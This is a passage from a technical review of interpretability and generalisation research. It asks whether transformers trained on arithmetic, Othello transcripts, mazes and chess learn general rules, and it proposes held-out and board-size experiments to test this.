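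This points to a weakness in how they define the two kinds of reasoning. A model with a correct rule but imperfect execution will always fail the test if any drop in accuracy is taken to show reliance on cases. No model can clearly pass if the absence of a hole can mean that the experimenters removed the wrong cases. The position of the errors is more informative than their number. Errors that increase with distance from the training data suggest interpolation between neighbours, and errors that follow a carry boundary suggest a missing step.

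Hu and colleagues also put a program for long addition in the input and trained GPT-3.5 to quote each line as it executed that line. After training on only 100 examples with up to five digits, the model was over 95% accurate on sums with twelve digits. Most of the remaining mistakes were in basic operations, such as dropping two digits from a list instead of one. So a transformer can carry out a general procedure for addition, even though training on answers alone often fails to teach it one.

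### A different architecture

If the hole depends on a network's inductive bias, a different architecture trained on the same data might not have one. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, report such a case. Their network is a transformer with a change to its attention layers. Before the attention step, an ordinary transformer multiplies its activations $X$ by matrices of weights. FANformer first computes

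$$[\cos(W_pX)\;\|\;\sin(W_pX)\;\|\;(W_{\bar p}X+B_{\bar p})],$$

where $\|$ joins the parts into one vector and the $W$ matrices and $B_{\bar p}$ are learned. The network therefore has sine and cosine functions available from the start and doesn't have to approximate them.

A pretrained FANformer with about a billion parameters and OLMo-1B, the ordinary transformer it is based on, were each trained for 500 epochs on addition modulo 113 and on $a+2b+3$, with a square of input pairs left out of the training data. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training questions. OLMo-1B's accuracy fell almost to zero in the centre of the missing square, as GPT-2's had. FANformer showed no obvious drop in accuracy there on either task.

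Dong and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. A narrower interpretation is that FANformer has functions that suit these particular rules. Modular addition is periodic, and the clock algorithm consists of sines and cosines. The formula $a+2b+3$ is not periodic as a whole, but its last digit repeats every ten steps in $a$ and every five in $b$. Dong and colleagues did not test plain addition, where the hole first appeared. Its last digit is also periodic, so FANformer might well do better there.

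The two models also came from separate pretraining runs with different amounts of text, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the difference. "No obvious hole" describes a map of accuracy, on which scattered errors could be hard to see. Still, the result fits the argument about underdetermination, because the two networks agreed almost perfectly on the training data but gave different answers in the region it left out. This makes it hard to treat the hole as a property of neural networks in general.

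### Missing velocities in video

Gaps of this kind also affect models that predict physical motion. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on videos of simulated balls. The generator receives the opening frames and produces the rest. In the simplest setting, the ball moves in a straight line at constant speed, so the correct rule is to keep the speed from the opening frames.

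Kang and colleagues withheld a middle range of velocities from the training videos. In one experiment, the videos contained only speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. Given a ball with an intermediate speed, the generator tended to speed it up or slow it down until its speed was close to one of the two training ranges. It handled most of the missing speeds correctly when the gap was narrower. Restoring part of the missing range also helped, even though the number of training videos stayed at 200,000.

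These generators do not predict one token at a time, so the comparison with Othello-GPT is loose. But the experiment avoids the difficulty with digits and carries, because the withheld videos require no step that was missing from training. The rule is the same at every speed, and the model only has to continue what it is shown. The failure depended on the width of the gap, as it did for GPT-2 on addition.

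### A held-out region for Othello

An equivalent experiment in Othello would better withhold a combination of squares that each appear in training than remove one square entirely. Removing a square would leave its token untrained, so a failure there wouldn't show whether the model had learned the rules. The skewed set doesn't withhold such a combination, so the experiment described next is a proposal and its outcomes are predictions.

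One experiment would withhold every diagonal capture in which the new disc and the disc at the other end of the run are both in the quadrant from A1 to D4, such as a move at A4 that captures B3 using a disc at C2. This would remove 18 of the 960 patterns that can make a move legal on an 8×8 board. The training data would still include all 60 playable squares, captures along rows and columns in this quadrant, and diagonal captures everywhere else.

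Building the training set by generating random games and deleting those that contain a withheld capture would leave many positions where such a capture was legal but nobody played it. Even a network with a perfect grasp of Othello would learn to avoid these captures, just as it would learn to avoid C5 from a training set with no moves there.

To avoid this, the experimenters can have the generator choose at random among the legal moves other than withheld captures, and ignore the network's prediction at every step where a withheld capture was available. The network then receives no evidence for or against those choices. If a player's only legal moves are withheld captures, the transcript should stop there, because continuing would make it look as if the player had forfeited the turn.

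The usual measure, whether the network's top move is legal, would be almost useless here because the top move could always be another legal move. A better measure is the probability the network gives to the withheld capture at the first position in a game where one becomes available. When $N$ moves are legal, a network trained on uniformly random choices should give each a probability of about $1/N$. With ten legal moves, the capture would get about 10% if the network applies the general rule and close to zero if it treats the move as illegal.

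The 18 patterns fall into two groups. In 7 of them, a longer capture from the same square in the same direction extends past the quadrant and so remains in training. A move at A1 that outflanks B2 against C3 is withheld, for example, but the network can still see A1 outflank B2, C3 and D4 against E5. In the other 11, including the move from A4 to C2, the network never sees the square make any capture in that direction. This separates three of the four hypotheses about how a network might play well. (The skewed set has already ruled out recall.)

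| Hypothesis | Probability on the 7 with longer versions in training | Probability on the 11 without |
|---|---|---|
| Local heuristics, one per pattern | Near zero | Near zero |
| Full board, separate rules for each square | About $1/N$, if each rule ignores the length of the run | Near zero |
| Full board, shared rule | About $1/N$ | About $1/N$ |

Local heuristics might also raise the probability of any empty square beside an opposing disc, so the experimenters should compare the withheld captures with illegal moves in similar places. The opposite quadrant, from E5 to H8, is another control because a half-turn of the board maps one quadrant onto the other, which makes their captures equally frequent in ordinary random play. The experimenters should also run the same test on a network trained on unfiltered games, in case the positions are unusually difficult.

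The capture rule determines which discs flip as well as which moves are legal. Some moves capture along a row and a withheld diagonal at once. The network can recognise such a move as legal from the row alone, but it has to flip the discs on the diagonal to keep the board correct. A probe trained only on permitted games could read the colours of those discs, and the result could be compared with the network's predictions for moves whose legality depends on them. The network might get legality right and the flips wrong, or the reverse, because it might use different computations to decide whether a diagonal capture is legal and to update the colours.

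The test is fair only if we assume that captures work the same way in every quadrant. The training data contain enough captures along rows and columns to determine where each square lies, so a network that had inferred the grid could work out which squares form the missing diagonals.

A good experiment would train several networks from different random starting weights and vary how much is left out of the training data, from a single pattern to all the diagonal captures on one side of the board. The arithmetic experiments that removed a region suggest that a network of Othello-GPT's size would fail on at least the 11 patterns that don't have a longer version. However, every Othello game uses captures in many directions from dozens of squares, and that variety may make a network more likely to learn a shared rule than a table of sums does.

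## Experiments that change the size of the board or maze

Leaving captures out of the training data does not change the board. A larger board would be a more demanding test, because rules that a network learned separately for each square would not extend to new squares. But running Othello-GPT on a larger board would reveal almost nothing, for reasons mostly unrelated to world models.

### The obstacles for Othello-GPT

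Othello-GPT has no tokens for the 36 outer squares of a 10×10 board. To run the network on that board, an experimenter would have to make up input vectors and output weights for them.

Sequence length causes a similar problem. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks with the same number and width of layers as Othello-GPT on several variants of the game. These networks learn a separate positional encoding for each of 59 positions, which is enough because there is nothing left to predict after the sixtieth move. A full 10×10 game lasts 96 moves and would need 36 more encodings, all untrained. If a network failed on such a game, this would show only that it had received untrained inputs.

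An experimenter could avoid the new tokens by using 10×10 games that begin with a long series of moves in the central 8×8 area. While the outer squares are empty, no capture can use them, so a move in the central area is legal exactly when it would be legal on an 8×8 board, and it flips the same discs. Othello-GPT would do as well on these moves as it does on an 8×8 board, but so would any network that had learned only the 8×8 game, which makes this part of the test too easy. Once a player uses an outer square, the test cannot continue because the network has no token for the move.

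### A 6×6 game on an 8×8 board

A smaller board avoids both obstacles. A 6×6 board fits in the middle of an 8×8 one, from B2 to G7, and Othello-GPT has tokens for all 32 playable squares of the smaller board. While the surrounding squares are empty, the legal moves on the 6×6 board are the legal 8×8 moves that fall inside it, so every 6×6 game starts out as a valid 8×8 game.

For example, suppose a game opens E3, D3, C2, F5, C5. On an 8×8 board, White has six legal moves: B1, B5, C3, D2, E2 and F3. B1 captures the discs on C2, D3 and E4 because White has a disc on F5, at the other end of the diagonal. On a 6×6 board, B1 doesn't exist, but the other five moves are legal.

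A network trained on random 8×8 games should give each of the six moves a probability of about 1/6, which is correct because nothing in the transcript indicates a smaller board. An experimenter who applied the 6×6 rules would still count B1 as an error. Ignoring the outer squares would remove these errors, but any network that plays well on 8×8 would then pass.

The two games diverge when a player has no legal move on the small board but could still play on the outer ring. The 6×6 player must pass, but Othello-GPT's transcripts have no token for a pass. If the transcript is read as an 8×8 game, the next move is assigned to the wrong player and may well be illegal. From then on, the network's errors come from the invalid transcript, not from misunderstanding the smaller board.

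Until that point, 6×6 games are possible but rare under Othello-GPT's training distribution. Suppose that half of the legal 8×8 moves were on the outer ring at each of the last 20 moves of a 6×6 game. Random play would then stay inside the small board with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about 19 times in 20 million games. Shrinking the board therefore tests the network on rare positions from the game it was trained on. For 6×6 Othello to be a separate game, the training data would need to indicate the board size.

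### Small mazes inside a larger grid

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, avoided the token problem by giving each cell of a 7×7 grid its own token in advance. They trained transformers only on 5×5 mazes with every cell connected and 6×6 mazes with sparser connections, all inside that grid. All 49 coordinates appeared in training, so a full 7×7 maze would be out-of-distribution but contain no unfamiliar tokens.

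The network receives each maze as text, beginning with a list of all the connections between neighbouring cells, in random order. Each connection takes four tokens: a coordinate, a linking symbol, another coordinate and a semicolon. The start and target follow, and the network has to write out the path between them. Since the mazes have no loops, there is only one correct path.

Spies and colleagues trained many transformers and studied the best one with each of two types of positional encoding. The model with learned encodings, nicknamed Stan, solved 96.6% of the mazes. The other, Terry, solved 94.3% and used rotary encodings, which a formula computes. They rotate the vectors that the attention heads compare, by an angle proportional to position. For a vector $q$ at position $m$ and a vector $k$ at position $n$, the attention score depends on

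$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\,k,$$

where $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$. Only the distance $n-m$ matters. A head that learns to attend to the token three places back can therefore do so anywhere in the text, whereas with learned encodings it needs training at each position.

Spies and colleagues then tested the transformers on mazes with more connections than any in training. Only models with rotary encodings had any success.

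It is hard to tell how much of this result is due to maze size. A maze without loops that connects every cell of an $n\times n$ grid has $n^2-1$ connections, so its list takes 96 tokens for a 5×5 maze, 140 for a 6×6 maze and 192 for a 7×7 maze. In this format, more connections always mean longer text, and in fully connected mazes both increase with grid size. The models with learned encodings might have failed on lists this long even if the grid had stayed the same size.

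Stan's attention heads provide some evidence that length was the problem. Three heads in the first layer collect each connection's coordinates at the semicolon that follows it, by attending one and three tokens back. After about position 100, they instead attend five and seven tokens back, to the previous connection's coordinates. The connection list for a complete 5×5 maze ends at token 96, so the switch probably occurs because the positional encodings had little training on connections that late in the list.

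An experiment with internal edits supports the same conclusion. Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, and found features that stand for individual connections. They switched on the feature for a missing connection and checked whether the model's path changed as if the connection existed. In Stan, this worked in 35% of cases, even though Stan failed when the text contained the additional connection. Every attempt to remove a connection from Stan failed, because each one had to start from a text with one connection too many.

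The path-finding part of Stan could therefore handle an extra connection at least some of the time, and the longer text was a separate obstacle. But 35% is a modest success rate for one extra connection, when a complete 7×7 maze has 24 more than a complete 5×5 one. Loops may have caused some of the failures, because adding a connection to a fully connected maze always creates a loop, and the training mazes had none.

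Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found that a model trained on mazes without forks did slightly worse on 6×6 mazes than on larger ones. They suggest this is because the prompts for the smaller mazes were shorter than those in training. If so, a drop in accuracy after a change of size may reflect prompt length rather than a failure to represent the new maze correctly.

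### Theories of length generalisation

Othello games also get longer as the board grows, because an $n\times n$ board has $n^2-4$ playable squares. Theories of when transformers can handle longer sequences are therefore relevant, although they mostly concern simpler tasks.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed an influential conjecture based on RASP-L, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A RASP-L program can apply a function to each token or combine information from earlier tokens, as an attention head does. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions.

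According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer sequences if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program describes the solution, and the training data rule out any shorter program that would fail on other lengths. Zhou and colleagues summarise this as transformers tending to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

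Their experiments mostly supported this. Transformers trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. They also generalised well when sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a list without repeats. They did not generalise well on ordinary addition or parity (deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones). On both tasks, accuracy was no better than chance when the test sequences were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

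The transformers generalised even though they used learned positional encodings, because Zhou and colleagues shifted the training examples to random places in the input, which trained every encoding. Learned encodings therefore don't always prevent generalisation, and Stan might have done better with similar training. The transformers that learned to count failed to generalise at all when every training sequence had the same length. Training on a single board size may have a similar effect, because a program with the edges of that board written into it would fit all the data.

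Later work replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier tokens that meet some condition and compare the counts. C-RASP has a more precise theory, including a proof that, under an idealised model of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks it can express. In experiments reported in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed highly accurate at lengths up to 500 if C-RASP could express the task. On other tasks, accuracy fell as the strings got longer. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls this the most predictive framework available.

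*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task with a short RASP program may still be hard for a transformer to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together.

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, come closest to the problem of board size. They study whether a transformer can check that a sequence of actions is valid and reaches a goal, including when the sequence is longer and involves more objects than any in training. Their extension of C-RASP covers this growth in both length and vocabulary.

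Whether transformers can learn to check plans at any length depends on what the actions do. If every action always changes the facts it affects, a transformer can determine whether a fact is true by counting. For example, suppose a bag starts empty, and players can add a red ball only when there is none and remove it only when it is there. The ball is in the bag exactly when the additions outnumber the removals. Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to check plans made of such actions at any length. They can't prove this for all actions with conditional effects, where the result of an action depends on the current state. One counterexample is the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button switches nearby lights on or off, so the final state depends on whether each light was switched an odd or even number of times.

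Othello moves have conditional effects, because the same move flips different discs in different positions. The theorem about planning therefore neither guarantees success on Othello nor shows that it is impossible. A disc has the colour of the last player who placed or flipped it. Although this rule sounds simpler than parity, it is hard to determine which moves flipped the disc, because that depends on the colours of other discs at the time, which depend on earlier flips. If this chain of dependencies grows with the board, eight layers may be too few to follow it on a large board, even for a network that handles 8×8 well.

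The theory also requires a form of symmetry that Othello-GPT has no particular reason to learn. If $f(c_i,c_j)$ is the interaction between the tokens for objects $i$ and $j$, then

$$f(c_i,c_j)=f(c_{i+\delta},c_{j+\delta})$$

for every shift $\delta$. On a board, this roughly means that two squares interact in the same way wherever the pair is located. The condition makes sense if all boards share the numbering of one large grid, so that the step from a square to its right-hand neighbour is always the same. If each board has its own numbering by columns, the step is 8 on an 8×8 board and 10 on a 10×10 one.

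None of these results gives a practical estimate of how many board sizes a network would need. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no general method can compute the training length that guarantees generalisation for C-RASP programs. For fixed-precision transformers a bound exists, but it is exponential. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) finds that, for a single layer, the training length needed grows with vocabulary size, among other factors, and larger boards have larger vocabularies. These are worst-case bounds, so an actual network may need much shorter training sequences. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) reports that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones, which suggests including some large boards in the training data.

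### Networks that accept any size

Some game-playing networks can process boards of different sizes without new tokens. *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) modifies AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The final layers of AlphaZero's network need an input of fixed size. AlphaViT replaces the network with a transformer designed for images, which turns the area around each square into a vector using the same weights for every square. The transformer rescales its learned grid of position vectors to fit the board.

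Fujita trained separate versions on 8×8 and 6×6 Othello and had each play on both boards. The table gives their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength relative to the other players on the same board. AlphaViD is a variant with an extra component for choosing moves, and Minimax is a conventional search program.

| Player | Training | Rating on 8×8 | Rating on 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaViT | 8×8 Othello | 2017 | 1819 |
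| AlphaViT | 6×6 Othello | 1482 | 1963 |
| AlphaViT | Three games on large boards, including 8×8 Othello | 1910 | 1090 |
| AlphaViD | 8×8 Othello | 1896 | 1585 |
| AlphaViD | 6×6 Othello | 1184 | 1803 |
| Tree search without a network, 400 simulations | None | 1373 | 1579 |
| Minimax | None | 1140 | 1363 |
| Random moves | None | 783 | 874 |

A player rated $\Delta$ points above an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$. On the 6×6 board, the AlphaViT trained on 8×8 would therefore score about 30% against the one trained on 6×6. On the 8×8 board, the AlphaViT trained on 6×6 would score about 4% against the one trained on 8×8. It is still stronger there than tree search without a network, so some of what it learned on the small board is useful on the large one.

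A model that accepts a new board size may not play well on it. The AlphaViT trained on three games was strong on 8×8 but weaker than minimax on 6×6. The version trained only on 8×8 Othello had the same architecture but did far better on 6×6. The AlphaViD trained on 6×6 was only slightly stronger than minimax on 8×8.

Fujita's design provides much of what Othello-GPT has to learn. The network receives the current board, so it doesn't have to track which discs have flipped. It applies the same filter to every part of the board, and its position vectors already form a grid. AlphaZero-style search also relies on a program that implements the rules, so a player can't lose track of the position or choose an illegal move. The ratings therefore show how well strategy transfers between board sizes, but they provide little evidence about whether a sequence model can learn the rules in a form that extends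 to a new board.

The same caution applies to other designs that accept different board sizes. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) describes an earlier version of AlphaZero, by Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, that accepts Othello boards with sides from 5 to 16. It uses a graph neural network, which applies the same function across the board to pass information between connected squares. The designers supply the connections, so the network does not have to learn which squares touch.

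Researchers have trained recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on small mazes and run them for more steps on larger ones. This can work because some methods for solving mazes repeat a simple rule. In a maze without loops, for example, filling in every dead end except the start and the target creates new dead ends, and after enough repetitions only the path remains. The rule is local and the same in every cell, so a larger maze takes more repetitions but the rule stays the same. A network that learned such a rule would have a general procedure, but its designers would have provided the grid, the use of one rule for all cells and the extra steps.

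*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies repetition to sequences by running the same transformer layers more times on harder problems. These looped transformers generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives in the paper's experiments. A looped transformer could in principle update an Othello board once per move, which would remove the limit of eight layers, but it would still have to learn the board's geometry from transcripts.

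### A board-size test for transcript-trained networks

No published study up to late 2026 appears to have trained a network on Othello transcripts from some board sizes and tested it on another, so the experiment described here is a proposal. Recent work has kept the 8×8 board. Chawla and colleagues varied the rules and tokens, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) examines rule violations in the standard Othello-GPT.

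The experiment would use a 12×12 grid with a token for each of its 144 squares, plus one token for the start of a game and one for a forfeited turn. The games would take place on boards with sides of 6, 8, 10 or 12 squares, placed at random within the grid. Each of the 100 squares inside the grid's outer border would appear in different games as a corner, an edge or part of the interior. Squares on the border could only be corners or edges. The network would use rotary encodings, and the experimenters would shift the games to random places in the input, as Zhou and colleagues did.

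The network also needs the board's size as input. A single token for each size would bring back the original problem, because the token for a withheld size would be untrained. Instead, each transcript could begin with the coordinates of two opposite corners. The pair of corners for a withheld board would be new, but each corner's token would have appeared in training with smaller boards that share that corner.

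The signal matters because the correct prediction can depend on it. Chawla and colleagues give a formula for the best prediction when a sequence of moves $s$ could come from more than one game $g$:

$$P(x\mid s)=\sum_g P(g\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x\in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}.$$

Here, $V(s,g)$ is the set of legal moves, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if $x$ is legal and 0 otherwise. If a game opens E3, D3, C2, F5, C5, and 6×6 and 8×8 boards are equally likely, the best probability for B1 without a signal of board size is $\frac12\cdot\frac16=\frac1{12}$. With the signal, it is 1/6 on the larger board and zero on the smaller one. Experimenters can therefore give the network the same moves with different corners and check whether its predictions change as they should.

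One network would train on boards with sides of 6, 8 and 12, with 10 withheld. Its training games would last up to 140 moves and include captures of up to ten discs, so a 10×10 game would be new only in the size of the board. Another network would train on sides of 6, 8 and 10, with 12 withheld, so its test would also involve longer games and longer captures. Comparing the two would separate changes that occurred together in the maze experiments. Unlike the 10×10 test, the 12×12 test is fair only if the length of a capture does not matter.

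The error rate of the network's top move would be a poor measure, because the number of legal moves differs between boards. Chawla and colleagues use a score that allows for this,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D(P\,\|\,Q)}{D(P\,\|\,U)},$$

where $P$ is the correct distribution, $Q$ is the network's prediction, $U$ gives every token the same probability, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A perfect prediction scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Their networks scored above 0.98 on every variant. By comparison, suppose that a 10×10 position has 10 legal moves and 50 empty squares. Spreading the probability evenly over the empty squares would score about 0.40 with a vocabulary of 146 tokens. A network would have to score well above such simple strategies to provide evidence of a general rule.

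The location and timing of errors would also help to distinguish between explanations:

| Result on the withheld size | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Correct on 10×10 and on 12×12 | One rule for all the sizes tested |
| Correct on 10×10, errors on 12×12 only after move 96 | A rule that extends to new sizes, but fails on longer sequences |
| Correct on 10×10, errors on 12×12 mainly for captures of nine or ten discs | A rule limited to the run lengths in training |
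| On 10×10, predictions stop at the edges of an 8×8 board or continue past the real edges | Separate rules for each size, with the network using those for a similar size |
| Errors across the whole 10×10 board | No usable rule for a new size, or a failure to process the pair of corners |

A network trained on only three board sizes might easily learn three separate sets of rules. Rectangular boards would make this harder. With sides of 6, 8, 10 or 12, there are 16 possible shapes, and withholding only the 10×10 board would leave six training shapes with one side of 10. A harder test could withhold all seven shapes with a side of 10. Withholding board shapes resembles removing a square of sums in the arithmetic experiments.

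The most important control is a network with the same architecture trained on every board size. If the control also makes many errors on 10×10 boards, it may have too few layers or too little data. In that case, the failure of a network trained without 10×10 boards would not be evidence that it lacks a general rule. Data could be a constraint, because Yuan and Søgaard's networks needed more than 2 million random 8×8 games to become accurate. Each size might need tens of millions of games.

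In experiments on rule variants, Chawla and colleagues found that a network trained on two versions of Othello used largely the same internal representation of the board for both. This held even when each square had a different token in each version, although the two representations then differed by a rotation. A network trained on several board sizes might also share its representation across them, which would make one rule for all sizes easier to learn than a separate rule for each. But those networks had trained on both versions, so the result does not show that a shared representation would extend to a version missing from training.

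Success would also not show that Othello-GPT itself has a general rule. Games at different places in the grid and on boards of different sizes provide evidence that the same rules apply everywhere, and that evidence is missing when a network is trained only on a fixed 8×8 board.

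## Experiments with unfamiliar positions on the same board

Experimenters can avoid most of the complications of a larger board by keeping the board the same and changing only the position. Chess suits this approach well. A position with three white queens uses the same 64 squares and the same symbols as any other, and each queen moves as queens always do. Only the combination of pieces is new. (The rules also stay the same, unlike in experiments that give chat models altered rules of chess.)

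### Chess positions with promoted pieces

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) built such a test around pawn promotion, the rule that a pawn reaching the far end of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen. They started with ChessBench, a dataset of about 528 million positions from games on the website Lichess, each paired with the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. They removed about 2.5 million positions that only promotion can produce, in which a player has more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Then they trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the rest.

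The network receives the position as a short text called a FEN string, which lists the pieces on each row, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights. It chooses one of 1,968 possible moves. It can choose an illegal one, so the share of legal moves reflects what it has learned about the rules.

Mészáros and colleagues use the term *rule extrapolation* for the ability to follow the rules in situations outside the training distribution. The term comes from earlier work by Mészáros and others, in which language models had to complete strings that already broke one of the rules behind the training data. For example, suppose every training string has equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's first. A string that begins with "ba" breaks the rule about order, but a model can still complete it with equal numbers of a's and b's.

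The table shows the results for the chess network. Each set has 1,000 positions, except the set of 959 starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. The top-ten figures exclude positions with fewer than ten legal moves.

| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles like those in training | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
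| Game positions like those in training | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

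Despite its perfect scores on familiar positions, the network may occasionally make illegal moves in them. In complete games of standard chess against Stockfish, 99.92% of its moves were legal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the errors may come from promotions during play, which put 0.29% of its positions outside the training distribution. But promotions could account for all the errors only if the network chose illegal moves in more than a quarter of those positions, and in the tests above it did so less than 3% of the time. More likely, the network also makes rare mistakes in familiar positions. At an error rate of 0.08%, 2,000 test positions would contain fewer than two errors on average, so finding none is unsurprising.

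### Knowing the rules and playing well

The network can make legal moves without making good ones, most clearly on the crowded boards, where White has a king, 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights, and Black has only a king. On these boards, the network made a legal move 90.2% of the time, but it matched Stockfish's first choice only 2.0% of the time and one of its top ten 13.8% of the time. This is no better than picking legal moves at random. By a rough count, such a board has about 70 legal moves, so a random one would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and one of its top ten about 14% of the time.

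However, agreement with Stockfish is a harsh measure here, because White has so many extra pieces that even an excellent player might often choose a different winning move. The same problem probably affects the positions with too many pieces of one type, because a player with three queens is usually winning easily. Puzzles avoid the problem because they normally have only one good move, and in puzzles the promoted pieces reduced agreement only from 70.5% to 67.7%. The network solved 54.7% of these puzzles from start to finish, compared with 58.8% of the familiar ones. So at least some of its strategy carries over to the new positions.

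Complete games are a better test of strategy. Mészáros and colleagues held tournaments between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In standard chess, the network scored 61% and came third of the six players. In Chess960, it scored 36% and came fifth. (The Chess960 games began after full-strength Stockfish had played ten moves for each side, so the players did not have to handle the shuffled starting position themselves.)

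They also tested the network on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The training data had no positions without a white king, but the network still made legal moves 95.96% of the time. It came last, scoring 15% against a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black and only 31 as White. This is slightly surprising, because only Black's goal changes, while White still has to checkmate a king. Perhaps the network learned to capture pieces in normal chess, and this also suits Black's new goal.

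On Lichess, however, where the network played people and other programs, shuffling the pieces did not seem to weaken it. Its rating was 1550 in fast games of standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also play worse in Chess960 because they depend on memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way in both games.

That may be part of the explanation, but the ratings are weak evidence. Each is based on only 100 games, and the two sets of opponents differed. Their average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and people were the opponents in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games. A player rated 1571 should score about 6% against opponents rated 2041, yet the network scored 30%, so either the opponents' ratings varied widely or the network's own rating had not settled. The tournament result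 is more reliable because the opponents were the same for both games. It shows that the network plays Chess960 clearly worse than standard chess, even though 99.36% of its Chess960 moves were legal.

### Baselines for a legality rate

The significance of a 97% legality rate depends on how well simpler strategies would do. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing at random from the 1,968 possible outputs would succeed about 1.5% of the time. That baseline is too easy, because a network could beat it without knowing much about chess.

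Always moving the king's pawn two squares forward would get a perfect score on the shuffled Chess960 starting positions, because the pawns stand on their usual squares and nothing blocks them. The network scored 96.5%. It played a legal pawn move in 851 of the 959 positions, a legal knight move in 74 and an illegal move in 34. In some of the 34, it may have tried to move a knight from its usual square when another piece stood there. It also played d2–d4 or c2–c4 in 72% of the positions, while Stockfish chose one of these moves in 28%. These starting positions therefore provide little evidence about rule extrapolation, and some of that evidence is unfavourable.

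The positions with promoted pieces are harder to pass by such a trick, but local rules could still be enough. Each output names a starting square and a finishing square, plus the new piece for a promotion, and a network could learn a separate condition for each output. For a queen move from d1 to h5, the condition would be that the player's queen is on d1, the three squares in between are empty and none of the player's own pieces is on h5. This condition is the same however many other queens are on the board. With about 525 million training positions, most of these conditions would have plenty of examples, so a network with separate rules for each square would handle a third queen as easily as one with a shared rule for all squares.

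These conditions fail when a move would expose the player's own king. A piece that shields its king from attack is pinned and may not move out of the line of attack. To recognise a pin, a network has to relate the move to a king and an attacking piece that may both be far away. Among the puzzles with promoted pieces, 342 positions had a pinned piece, and the network moved one illegally in 4 of them, which were its only illegal moves in the set. In one of the 4, a black queen appeared able to give checkmate but was shielding its king from a white queen.

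If a tenth of the otherwise possible moves in these positions belonged to pinned pieces, a network that ignored pins and chose uniformly at random would make about 34 illegal moves. This network made only four, so it probably takes pins into account. The real baseline may be quite different, though, because strong moves are not spread evenly among the pieces. Experimenters could measure the baseline by running a program that chooses good moves but ignores the safety of its own king.

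On the crowded boards, Black has only a king, so it can't pin any white piece. Any knight's move is legal unless one of White's own pieces is on the destination square. Exact local rules or an exact general rule would score 100%, but the network made 98 illegal moves in 1,000 positions. It seems to have learned approximations that become less reliable when the board is unusually full.

Holding out a region of the board would better show whether a network has learned a general rule or only local ones. Experimenters could remove every training position with a bishop in one quarter of the board, then test whether the network moves bishops correctly there. Only a network that uses the same bishop rule across the board should pass. Bishops suit this test better than knights because queens also move diagonally, so every output would still appear in training.

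### Testing rules and testing state tracking

All these results concern a network that can see the board. If $\sigma(s)$ is the position after a sequence of moves $s$, and $L$ gives the legal moves in a position, then the legal moves after $s$ are

$$W(s)=L(\sigma(s)).$$

The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained receives $\sigma(s)$ as input and only has to learn $L$, whereas Othello-GPT receives $s$ and has to learn both $\sigma$ and $L$. A high legality rate on FEN strings is therefore evidence about whether a network has learned the rules, but not about whether it can work out the position from the moves.

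A FEN string contains nearly the full game state, but it omits earlier positions. These matter because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Without them, the network can easily allow such draws by accident. It drew 41% of its fast games of standard chess on Lichess.

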